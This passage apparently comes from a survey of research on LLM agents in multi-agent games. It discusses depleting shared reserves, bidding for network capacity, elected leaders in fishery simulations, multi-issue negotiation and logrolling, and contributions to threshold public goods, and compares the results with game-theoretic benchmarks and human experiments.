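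They then computed two benchmarks. In the planner benchmark, one planner picks a common policy that gives the group the best service over time. This tests whether a path that preserves the reserve exists. In the open-access benchmark, each customer picks the policy that gives it the best service, given what the others do. Both benchmarks discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ per round. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a loss ten rounds away counts 60% as much as the same loss today, and with $\gamma = 0.90$ it counts 35% as much.

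The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half full, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The figures for the models are averages of ten runs of 24 rounds.

| Peak regrowth per round, against a need of 11 kWh | 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
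| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Planner, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, $\gamma = 0.90$ | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover their needs, so the prompt alone did not make them drain it. When regrowth fell short, they drew the reserve down. At the slowest regrowth, the reserve practically ran out in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. More than 90% of the expensive grid power was used in the second half of the run. The pattern also held when the researchers sped up regrowth and raised demand to match.

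At the slowest regrowth, the group could have saved the reserve by using only 1.83 kWh less per round, which is less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent. The open-access row for $\gamma = 0.95$ shows that even self-interested customers would have made this cut if they cared enough about later rounds. The agents behaved more like customers who care less about later rounds, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models contain any such discount factor.

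It is less clear that the agents' choices left them worse off within the run. The benchmarks assume that the reserve matters indefinitely, but the runs stopped after 24 rounds, at a point the agents did not know in advance. The benchmarks count a kilowatt-hour of grid power as a loss of 1 and a switched-off kilowatt-hour as a loss of one half. On that scale, switching off 1.83 kWh every round gives the group a loss of about 22 over 24 rounds. Grid power alone gave the GPT groups a loss of 17, the Grok groups 28 and the Gemini groups 40, and any demand they switched off adds to those figures. The loss would have kept growing if the runs had continued, because an empty reserve does not refill unless the agents put energy into it.

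### Capacity that comes back every round

A resource can be rivalrous without being depletable. A network link can carry only a limited amount of traffic at once, but its full capacity is available again in the next round. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) has Gemini Pro agents compete for such a link. Each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid.

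With two agents who value the whole link at 2, the payoff to agent 1 is

$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1 + x_2} - x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the bids. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the link, worth 1, and keeps 0.50 after paying. This is the Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the link but keeps 0.90. The temptation is to outbid a cooperative partner. An agent that raises its bid from 0.1 to about 0.35 keeps 1.21, and its partner's gain falls to about 0.35.

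The link carries the same traffic whether the agents bid high or low. When they bid low, the operator loses the money they save, so their cooperation resembles collusion among buyers.

The agents settled on low bids after being told in the prompt that everyone gains if all lower their bids together, and being advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents instructed to maximise their profit in the current round went to the Nash equilibrium instead. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, but provides little evidence about whether it would find one on its own.

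Punishment does less harm when the shared good can't run out. In a related game where two firms choose how much to produce, Yao and colleagues made one firm overproduce. The LLM agent raised its own output in response, then returned to cooperation when its rival cut back. This reduced profit but did no lasting damage. But agents that punished an overfisher by overfishing would destroy the fish stock they were trying to protect. The rate-limited API is closer to the network link than to the lake, because it recovers as soon as the agents slow down.

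### Greed, misreading and failed coordination

An agent that takes 20 tons from the lake in the first month may know that this does harm and not care. It may wrongly think the lake can sustain that catch. Or it may know the safe limit but expect the others to take 20 tons anyway, and so think its own restraint would be useless. Because the catch is the same in each case, only experiments that change one condition at a time can distinguish greed, misreading and failed coordination.

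Most of the ordinary groups collapsed under neutral instructions, with no greedy agent among them, but a greedy agent can do further damage. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of groups that survived the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

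Telling agents the safe limit should help only those that overfish because they misjudge it, not those that know it and don't care. Piatti and colleagues added a statement to every agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini groups had collapsed in the first month without the statement, but with it they lasted the full year and took the largest possible catch. GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models also lasted the year, while the Llama 2 groups still failed at once. Indifference to the lake alone therefore can't explain why the models that improved had failed before. But the statement also gave every agent the same number before anyone had spoken, so it may have worked partly by coordinating them.

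Other tests isolate the misreading better. Piatti and colleagues gave the models 150 problems that asked for the sustainable catch and stated that everyone would take the same amount, so there was nothing to coordinate and no rival to outdo. Accuracy on these problems explained 76% of the variation in survival time between models. This is a correlation, and stronger models may simply be better at both arithmetic and cooperation. Giving one agent the whole lake would be a more direct test, because if it still emptied the lake, neither rivalry nor poor coordination could be the reason.

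Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the setting to a shared house where agents have to clear accumulating trash. Eight of 11 models kept the house livable in every run, but only three of the 11 had sustained the fishery. Some groups discussed taking turns with the trash, as people often do with chores, but no group did so with the fish. The models may have associated chores with sharing and fishing with maximising the catch.

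Agents may also have done some of the draining in the energy experiment because they misread how the reserve regrows. The prompt described regrowth as faster when the reserve has room and zero when it is full, but did not mention that a nearly empty reserve hardly regrows. An agent could reasonably have concluded that drawing the reserve down would speed up its recovery. Each agent saw the inflow expected for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds from which to notice a decline.

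Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effects of limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth and failed coordination. In one of their checks, the models reasoned at greater length, and Gemini's reserve gap at the slowest regrowth fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT and Grok did not improve. Since the agents still could not communicate, insufficient reasoning must have caused much of Gemini's failure.

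The best evidence that failed coordination contributes to overuse comes from an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues stopped agents from talking. They tested the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and overuse rose by 22%. In the ordinary runs, more than half of what agents said was negotiation, and most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable level. But talking also spreads information, so some of its benefit may come from correcting agents that had misjudged the state of the lake.

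Groups of more than two agents sharing the network link learned to cooperate when they could see one another's actions. When they could see only the total, they behaved erratically. The link has no stock for them to misread, and the total and an agent's own bid are enough to calculate that agent's payoff. They seem to have needed to know which agents were cooperating.

### Electing someone to set the limit

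A leader can propose a limit before anyone has taken anything. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a version of GovSim with six cycles and an unpredictable rate of regrowth. Four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, each wrote a policy. The other agents voted, and everyone saw the winning policy before the harvest. Some groups had a single appointed leader instead, and others had none. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

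| Leadership | Average cycles survived | Groups that lasted all six | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Appointed, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, electing a leader raised the total harvest by 55% and survival time by 129% compared with having none. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents always took the entire stock in the first cycle, before they had a chance to talk.

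Comparing groups that elect a leader with groups that have none doesn't fully isolate the effect of leadership. All four candidates also harvest, and some have personalities that favour restraint, so an election adds careful fishers as well as a policy. The groups with an appointed prosocial leader are more informative. One restrained agent out of eight can't save a lake by its own small catch, so its policy and what it said in discussion must have changed how the others fished. Having a policy is not enough, since groups under a competitive leader also had one and collapsed almost immediately.

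Faulkner and colleagues found that prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none. An operator who can identify a prosocial agent would do better to appoint it than to hold an election, but voting protects a group that doesn't know which candidate to trust. The harvest was shared less equally in elected groups than under an appointed prosocial leader, because competitive candidates kept taking large catches after they lost.

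## Agreeing on common terms that can be set anywhere on a scale

When three firms' agents set a common retention period for their logs, all three have to accept the same number, though they can move towards it a day at a time. No agent can set the period on its own, whereas it could take fish from a lake without asking anyone. Countries bargain over terms of this kind when they negotiate tariffs or emissions limits.

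### Ideal values and weights

In a simple model of divisible compromise, each party has an ideal value for every issue and a weight that measures how much it cares about that issue. Every issue runs from 0 to 1, and each party's weights add up to 1. If the parties set issue $j$ at $x_j$, the agreement is worth

$$U_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl(1 - |x_j - p_{ij}|\bigr)$$

to party $i$, where $p_{ij}$ is its ideal value and $w_{ij}$ its weight. A party that gets its ideal value on every issue scores 1, and it loses points in proportion to its distance from the ideal.

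Suppose two of the firms, A and B, have to settle a retention period of 0 to 90 days and a notice period of 0 to 10 days before maintenance. A wants the maximum on both, and B wants the minimum on both. A gives retention a weight of 0.8 and notice a weight of 0.2, while B's weights are the other way round. With retention at $x_1$ and notice at $x_2$ on the scale from 0 to 1,

$$U_A = 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad U_B = 0.2(1 - x_1) + 0.8(1 - x_2)$$

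The last column of the table shows the total if both firms gave both issues a weight of 0.5.

| Retention | Notice | A | B | Total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 5 days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 days | 0 days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 90 days | 10 days | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 days | 10 days | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the firms set both terms at the midpoint, each scores 0.5. If A gets its way on retention and B gets its way on notice, each scores 0.8. With these weights, their scores add up to $1 + 0.6(x_1 - x_2)$, so the total is largest with the longest retention and the shortest notice. If each firm instead weights the two issues equally, the total is 1 at every setting, and they gain nothing by trading. The same is true if both firms give retention a weight of 0.8, because the gain comes from the difference between their weights.

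When two parties have opposite ideals on every issue, the best total is 1 plus half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. This is the same formula as for indivisible items, on a scale of 1 instead of 10. The best deal also resembles a division of items, since each issue is settled entirely in one party's favor.

Small steps are enough to reach this deal, as with a night that can be split. Suppose the firms are stuck at the midpoint, and A accepts one day less notice in exchange for nine more days of retention. Each firm loses 0.02 on one term and gains 0.08 on the other, so each is 0.06 better off. Five such swaps bring both to 0.8. Neither has to trust the other with much at once. In the newer version of their scaling study, Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining stayed more stable than their other two games when agents differed in capability, possibly for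 this reason.

### The easy midpoint

Agreement is easy because many deals are better than no deal. If the existing situation is worth 0.3 to each firm, about half of all possible pairs of settings are better for both. But fewer than one pair in a hundred comes within 5% of the best total. An agent that checks only whether an offer is better than the existing situation will accept the midpoint, and so will its partner, which gives them a total of 1.0 when they could have had 1.6.

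The firms may never notice the loss. They score the same, so the deal looks fair, and if neither knows the other's weights, neither can calculate how much more they could have scored. The midpoint is still better than deadlock, which would give each firm 0.3.

How much the midpoint wastes depends on how quickly users' losses grow as terms move away from their ideal. In the model above, each extra day away from the ideal adds the same loss. Suppose instead that the loss grows with the square of the distance, so being 60 days off is four times as bad as being 30 days off. The midpoint then gives each firm 0.75, while the best deal, with retention at 72 days and notice at 2 days, gives each firm 0.84. If each firm weights the two terms equally, the midpoint is itself the best deal. Splitting the difference is therefore a reasonable habit for an agent whose user mostly wants to avoid extremes,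 but a wasteful one for an agent whose user cares a lot about one term and little about the others.

The habit is worst when there is no conflict. Suppose both firms want the strongest available encryption for their logs. An agent that assumes they disagree and opens with a medium setting as a compromise wastes value for both. Negotiation researchers call such an issue compatible. Davidson and colleagues included compatible issues in some of their games and gave the parties different weights in others. In both kinds of game, both sides could get more than half of their maximum at the same time. The games had at most two issues, which left little room for more complicated packages.

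### Trading across issues

The exchange of retention for notice is logrolling, which *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines as trading concessions on issues one values less for gains on issues one values more. An agent that sees only its own payoffs has to discover these trades. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a candidate negotiate terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. They want the same thing on some terms and can trade on others. A candidate who wants to start late may have to give up some salary to learn whether the manager minds.

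In the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, agents knew what the other side wanted but seldom got anything in return for conceding it. Logrolling requires an offer to move towards what the agent believes the other side wants and also to improve the terms that matter most to the agent itself, so the researchers checked each new offer for both. The two sides' scores summed to 1.148 when each had a ranked list of the other's priorities and 1.096 when neither did. This gain of about 5% is small next to the 60% that A and B could gain over the midpoint, although the car buyers and sellers did not start from a midpoint and may have had less to trade.

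*From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that agents in 160 buyer–seller tasks easily reached deals, but seldom efficient ones. A Claude model came close to a Pareto-optimal deal in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both this efficient and reasonably even, with neither side taking more than about 72% of the surplus. Claude's efficient deals were lopsided more often than GPT-5.4's, so an agent that gets better at finding surplus does not necessarily divide it more evenly.

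### Six parties and a building project

Two parties can find a good trade by swapping small amounts back and forth, but with more parties, a swap that helps two may hurt a third. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested this with scoreable games, a negotiation-course exercise in which each party has a secret score for every possible outcome. Six parties negotiate over a construction project. They include its proposer, its funder, beneficiaries, environmentalists and people whom the project would disturb.

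The parties have to settle five issues, each with three to five options, so there are 720 possible deals. Some issues, such as the size of the project, are scales cut into a few steps. Others, such as its location, have no natural middle, so the games are only nearly divisible. A newer test, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), still uses this format, with five issues and four options for each. On one of its score sheets, the options for environmental and noise controls are worth 3, 0, 44 and 27 points to a party that can score 100 in all. That party loses at least 17 points if it gives up its favourite option.

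In the games of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the agents speak in random order for 24 turns, and then the proposer names the final deal. It passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals do, so agreement is much harder than between A and B, for whom about half of all settings were acceptable.

The table shows how often GPT-4 agents succeeded with different instructions for their private reasoning.

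| Instructions for private reasoning | Deals acceptable to five or more | Deals acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Score earlier deals, infer others' preferences, list candidates, choose one, plan ahead | 15% | 10% |
| Infer others' preferences, choose a deal, plan ahead | 81% | 33% |
| Choose a deal, plan ahead | 60% | 15% |

With the best instructions, the proposer gradually lowered its own score while the group's average score rose. With the full list of steps, the agents kept proposing deals close to their own ideals. Calculating their own scores more often may have drawn their attention to what they stood to lose. With 20 runs of each version, the drop from 81% to 60% could be due to chance, but the gap between 81% and 15% is too large for that.

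Even with the best instructions, the final proposal failed in about a fifth of runs, although in every run the proposer had at some point put forward a deal that would have passed.

All of these agents had instructions to compromise and to prefer any acceptable deal to none. In other runs, one agent had instructions to be greedy, or to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. Such an agent could change how the cooperative agents behaved, and they sometimes gave a greedy agent more of what it demanded.

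Two teams have since repeated this work with other models. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that larger models do better and that structured private reasoning helps. GPT-4o mini reached deals acceptable to five of the six parties in 30% of runs without such reasoning and in 70% to 80% with it. Each version was run only ten times, so 70% and 80% differ by a single run, which is too little to tell which reasoning steps matter most. GPT-4o mini never reached a deal acceptable to all six parties, while Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, did so in 30% of runs.

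García and colleagues also had the proposer work without hearing from the other five parties. In many versions of the game, it did about as well as a proposer that had negotiated with them. It could guess what a Department of Tourism or an Environmental League wanted from the name and the description of the issues. The other parties never vote. The software accepts or rejects the final deal by comparing it with their minimum scores, so they can influence the deal only by persuading the proposer. A group that bargains poorly may therefore still have a high success rate if its proposer guesses well.

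The second reproduction is more critical. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, confirmed that agents act greedily or destructively when instructed to, and that this hurts the group. But they found that models performed inconsistently across the games, so the results don't show that one model negotiates better than another. They also found little evidence that the games are diverse; all five concern construction projects.

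Some of the original success rates are probably too high. The scoring program lowered the proposer's minimum score by 10 points, although the rules offered those points only as a bonus for a unanimous deal. If the proposer failed to name a valid final deal, the program used the proposer's last valid one. When an agent forgot a formatting tag, the program sometimes showed that agent's private notes to the other agents, which the original study could count as leaking secrets. This mainly affected smaller models, because GPT-4 generally followed the format.

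Success rates also don't measure surplus. A deal that barely meets five parties' minimum scores counts the same as one that gives everybody far more. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues therefore also measured the sum of all scores, their product and the lowest score, which can show when five parties have combined against the sixth.

### A contract for a quantity and a payment

To measure how much surplus agents find, a researcher has to know the best possible deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a supply contract for which economists have worked this out. A buyer and a seller agree on the number of units to deliver, $q$, and on a total payment, $T$. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60 in the buyer's shop. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. If $D$ is the demand that occurs, the expected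 profits are

$$\pi_{\text{buyer}} = 60\,E[\min(D, q)] - T, \qquad \pi_{\text{seller}} = T - 30q$$

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, so the quantity alone determines the joint surplus, and the payment divides it. The best quantity equals average demand, because an unsold unit wastes $30 and a missed sale loses $30 of margin.

Compromising on the quantity can reduce the total surplus, even though compromising on the payment does not. Suppose average demand is either 40 or 80 units, and the agents settle on 60. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, they lose about 17% of the possible surplus when average demand is 80 and about 38% when it is 40. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, which is sensible for a seller that doesn't know the demand, but the agents then have to move away from that quantity to avoid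 the loss. Buyers that made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 of these games against copies of themselves, with up to ten rounds of offers and messages. They reached agreement in 98.9% of games and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The table groups the models into the three strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max), three middle ones, and three older or smaller ones.

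| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Older or smaller | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Failed talks cost only 1.1% of the possible surplus. Poor terms in contracts profitable for both sides cost 2.9%, and contracts that lost money for one side cost the remaining 0.6%. The agreement rate doesn't reflect the losses from signed contracts, and it counts even those that lost money for one side as successes. GPT-4o-mini made such a contract in 36.2% of its games, although its prompt told it to reject them.

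Liang and Xu also found that the LLM agents took longer than they would have in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides choose their best moves given their beliefs and update those beliefs from the offers they see. The LLM agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

The prompts gave the rate at which each side's profit shrank with every round. For an agent that keeps 90% of the value each round, $100 agreed in the third round is worth $81. For one that keeps 40%, it is worth $16. On this measure, delay cost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. In practice, a round between two LLM agents takes seconds, so few firms would lose that much by waiting. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test of how much slow bargaining would cost if profits shrank quickly with delay.

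The stronger models talked longer and captured more surplus, but this doesn't show that long talks produce good terms. Gemini-2.5-Flash captured 98.7% of the surplus in an average of 2.45 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini took 3.40 rounds and captured 84.6%.

The agents divided the surplus more evenly than they would have in equilibrium, where the more patient party gets more because it loses less by waiting. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but LLM buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, its equilibrium share was about 91%, but LLM buyers got 71%. The more even split did not reduce the joint surplus, because it changed only the payment. But a more patient firm lost a fifth or more of the surplus by sending an LLM agent that did not use this advantage.

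Who got the larger share also depended on the model. In self-play, buyers took 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's models. The mixed games suggest that Qwen buyers' large share was mainly due to weak selling rather than strong buying. When the three strongest models played one another, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, compared with 48% for Gemini-3-Pro and 43% for GPT-5.2.

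### Haggling over a single price

In TERMS-Bench, agents bargain over a single number, the price. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied scaling) tests 13 models against a scripted partner. The script sets how urgently the partner wants a deal, how fast it concedes and the worst price it will accept. Another model only puts the partner's offers into words. Every agent played the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in their results can't come from some agents getting easier partners.

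Eleven of the 13 models reached agreement at least 97% of the time when a deal was possible. But the share of the available surplus they won ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, there is $40 to divide. On average, Doubao would win about $21 of it and Claude about $28. Doubao agreed slightly more often than Claude. A trivial program that moved 30% closer to its limit with each offer also agreed 99.9% of the time, but won only 39% of the surplus.

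Nearly all the models avoided making a deal when no price could satisfy both sides, so their high agreement rates did not come from a willingness to accept any deal. When a deal was possible, they were poor at judging how hard to bargain.

All 13 models won less from scripted partners who revealed their attitude in their messages than from partners who bargained similarly but revealed little. The difference was between 1 and 6 percentage points. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Better information about the partner's limits did not reliably help either. When models received the exact probabilities that a perfect observer would have calculated from the partner's behaviour, the gap between their results and the best possible play closed by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but by only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

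TERMS-Bench measures the share of the surplus that one side gets. Every price between $60 and $100 creates the same $40 in total, so Doubao's roughly even splits left its own user with less money but did not reduce the total. A model that ranks first at haggling could still be bad at finding trades that help both sides. TERMS-Bench names negotiations over several issues as a next step.

### Terms without a payment

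A price can compensate one side for a concession elsewhere, but a treaty often has no such payment. Suppose A and B have agreed on 90 days of retention and no notice, worth 0.8 to each, and B then gets an outside option worth 0.85. If A could pay B with money worth one point per unit, it could pay 0.05 and keep 0.75. Without money, A has to accept 67.5 days of retention instead of 90 to match B's outside option. B barely cares about retention, so A loses 0.2 to give B 0.05, and the total falls from 1.6 to 1.45. When agents bargain over a treaty, a fairer division can therefore reduce the joint surplus, which never happens in TERMS-Bench.

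The supply contract has two terms but doesn't require logrolling, because the agents can first find the quantity that is best for both and then bargain over the payment. A and B can't settle their two terms separately, because neither firm will accept a bad result on one term without a good result on the other. So an agent could do very well on the supply contract and still propose the midpoint in a treaty.

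Treaties also bind parties who gain nothing from a trade between two others. Suppose the third firm, C, wants short retention and long notice, and gives each a weight of 0.5. At the midpoint, all three firms score 0.5. If A and B trade retention for notice, they get 0.8 each and C gets 0. The total rises only from 1.5 to 1.6, so most of what A and B gain comes at C's expense. If C can veto the deal and would score 0.3 without one, A and B can move only part of the way, for example to 63 days of retention and 3 days' notice. They then get 0.62 each, and C gets 0.3.

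## Funding a project that needs a minimum total

Firms that agree on a retention period don't have to pay for it, but when firms want to buy something together, each has a reason to let the others pay. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether the purchase needs a minimum total contribution.

### From a linear good to a minimum

The linear public good that Willis and colleagues use, which doubles contributions and splits them equally, has no minimum. If four agents start with 10 units each and agent $i$ contributes $g_i$, it ends with

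$$10 - g_i + \tfrac{2}{4}\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

If all four give everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps its 10 units, it ends with 25 and the others with 15. Because an agent gets back only half of what it gives, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give, which leaves each agent with 10.

Now suppose the contributions buy something worth 10 units to each agent, but only if they total at least 20. Each agent's best contribution now depends on what it expects from the others. If the other three have given 15 in total, the fourth can give 5 and end with 15. If it gives only 4, the project fails and it ends with 6, or with 10 if it gets its money back. If the others have given 20, it should give nothing. It should also give nothing if they have given less than 10, because it can't make up the difference.

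Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, explain why a required minimum helps a group fund a project. When a group can buy any amount of a good, it should keep spending until the last dollar brings only a dollar of total benefit to its members. Each member's share of that benefit is less than a dollar, so each gains by withholding the dollar. With a minimum, withholding a dollar can prevent the whole project from being funded.

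### Splitting a $12 bill

Suppose a backup service costs $12 a day and is worth $8 to firm A, $6 to firm B and $4 to firm C. Together they value it at $18, so buying it creates a surplus of $6. The table shows some of the ways their agents could pay. They get no refund if the total falls short.

| Payments by A, B, C | Total | Gains of A, B, C | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes, no firm would pay $12 alone |
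| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4, 2, 0 | Yes |
| 7, 5, 0 | 12 | 1, 1, 4 | Yes |
| 8, 0, 4 | 12 | 0, 6, 0 | Yes |
| 6, 4, 3 | 13 | 2, 2, 1 | No, any firm could pay $1 less |
| 5, 4, 2 | 11 | −5, −4, −2 | No, any firm would do better to add $1 |

Every split of exactly $12 is an equilibrium if no firm pays more than the service is worth to it, because a firm that paid less would lose the service and a firm that paid more would gain nothing.

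C can avoid paying because A and B together value the service at $14 and can cover its cost. B can avoid paying if A pays $8 and C pays $4. But A has to pay at least $2, because B and C would pay at most $10 together.

If C can commit to paying nothing before the others decide, A and B do best to cover the whole cost. But if B also commits to paying nothing, A faces a $12 bill for something worth $8, so nobody gets the service. The tactic fails when two agents use it, as with the stubborn agents that both insisted on Wednesday night.

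### Lindahl shares and the reason to understate

Lindahl cost sharing, which takes its name from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, charges each party according to what the good is worth to it. When the quantity can vary, each party faces its own price per unit. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices everybody wants the same quantity. If the project either happens or doesn't, many sets of prices meet these conditions. A natural choice is to make the payments proportional to value:

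$$c_i = 12 \times \frac{v_i}{8 + 6 + 4}$$

A then pays $5.33, B pays $4 and C pays $2.67, so each pays two-thirds of what the service is worth to it. The Nash bargaining solution would give each firm a gain of $2, with payments of $6, $4 and $2. A, which values the service most, pays less under Lindahl's rule.

Somebody has to know the values to set these shares. Suppose the agents report them, and C claims that the service is worth only $1 to its firm. The reported values then total $15, which is still enough to justify funding the service, and C's share falls from $2.67 to $0.80.

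The others have the same temptation. If B and C are honest, A can report $2 and pay only $2. B can report nothing and pay nothing if A and C are honest, and so can C if A and B are honest. But if all three do this, the reported values total $2, and the firms reject a service worth $18 to them.

Asking for payments instead of reports doesn't remove the problem when values are private. An agent that doesn't know what the others would pay has to weigh paying less against a higher risk that the project fails. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows each other's values, and warn that groups may fund too little when they don't.

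### What refunds change

If the agents pay $5, $4 and $2, they are $1 short. They don't get the service, and they lose the $11 unless their payments are refunded.

A refund therefore reduces how much an agent has to trust the others. Suppose each firm has to pay its Lindahl share, and A thinks the others will pay theirs with probability $p$. Without refunds, A expects to gain $8p - 5.33$, so it should pay only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The same threshold applies to B and C, since each also pays two-thirds of its value. If the firms split the bill equally instead, A needs to be 50% confident and B 67%, while C gains nothing even if it is certain the others will pay. With refunds, any chance of success is enough to make paying worthwhile for a firm whose share is below its value.

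Even with refunds, C can pay nothing while A and B cover the cost, because a refund applies only when the project fails. Refunds may also encourage hard bargaining, since an agent that pledges too little risks only losing the project.

Refunds also do not eliminate the equilibrium in which nobody pays, and they add new ones. If A, B and C pledge $3, $2 and $1, the total is $6 short, and no firm would cover the gap alone. Each would cut its payment to zero without refunds, but with them a failed pledge costs nothing, so no firm has a reason to change its pledge. In this example, pledges can stall at any total up to $9.

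Bagnoli and Lipman argue that careful players would not stay there. With refunds, a firm never gains by pledging more than the service is worth to it, so suppose that none does, and that each firm has a tiny chance of pledging a different amount by mistake. If A pledges $3, B and C must pledge $9 between them. B never pledges more than $6 and C normally pledges $1, so both would have to make a mistake. If A pledges $6, a mistake by B alone can be enough, and A then gains $2. One mistake is much more likely than two, so A should pledge more. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that when a project is worth more than it costs, only pledges that add up to exactly the cost pass this kind of test.

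That result explains why failure is fragile under refunds, but it doesn't settle which of the many exact divisions of the cost the agents should choose. The choice is harder still if they can't adjust their payments. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses games in which each player pays a fixed amount or nothing. Suppose three firms each value a $12 service at $8 and can pay either $6 or nothing. Any outcome in which exactly two pay is an equilibrium, with each payer gaining $2 and the third firm gaining $8.

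Unless they talk, the firms can't decide which of them stays out. With refunds, they also have an equilibrium in which each firm pays with a probability of 40% and they get the service only about 35% of the time. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium without refunds in which players don't randomise is still an equilibrium with refunds.

### Human groups with and without refunds

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) tested refunds with students in groups of ten. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and privately decided how many to contribute. If the group reached the threshold, everyone received the same reward. The table shows some of the 25-round sessions in which players could give any amount. Where two groups played the same game, it gives both results.

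| Threshold | Reward per player | Refund | Average total in the last five rounds | Rounds that reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | No | 0.3 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | Yes | 49.2 | 7 |
| 50 | 30 | No | 5.7 and 50.9 | 1 and 11 |
| 50 | 30 | Yes | 50.3 | 15 |
| 75 | 10 | No | 2.2 | 2 |
| 75 | 10 | Yes | 73.8 and 65.9 | 2 and 3 |
| 75 | 32.5 | No | 3.6 | 4 |
| 75 | 32.5 | Yes | 75.7 | 9 |

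In the top two rows, the project is worth 75 tokens to the group, one and a half times its cost of 50, which is the same ratio as for the backup service. Both groups without refunds stopped contributing. The group with refunds kept contributing, but it averaged just under 50 tokens and reached the threshold in only two of the last five rounds.

Cadsby and Maynes suggest that players with a refund kept trying to pay a little less while still getting the project funded. Without a refund, the same behaviour made others afraid of losing their money, and they stopped paying. When the reward was small, refunds therefore increased contributions much more than they increased the number of completed projects. With a larger reward, contributions reached the required total more often.

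The number of groups is small, and results depend heavily on who happens to be in each group. Of the two groups that played for a reward of 30 without refunds, one reached the threshold 11 times and the other once. Two of the ten players in the less successful group gave almost nothing throughout. Across all 45 sessions, refunds clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds when the threshold was 50 or 75 tokens, but not when it was 25.

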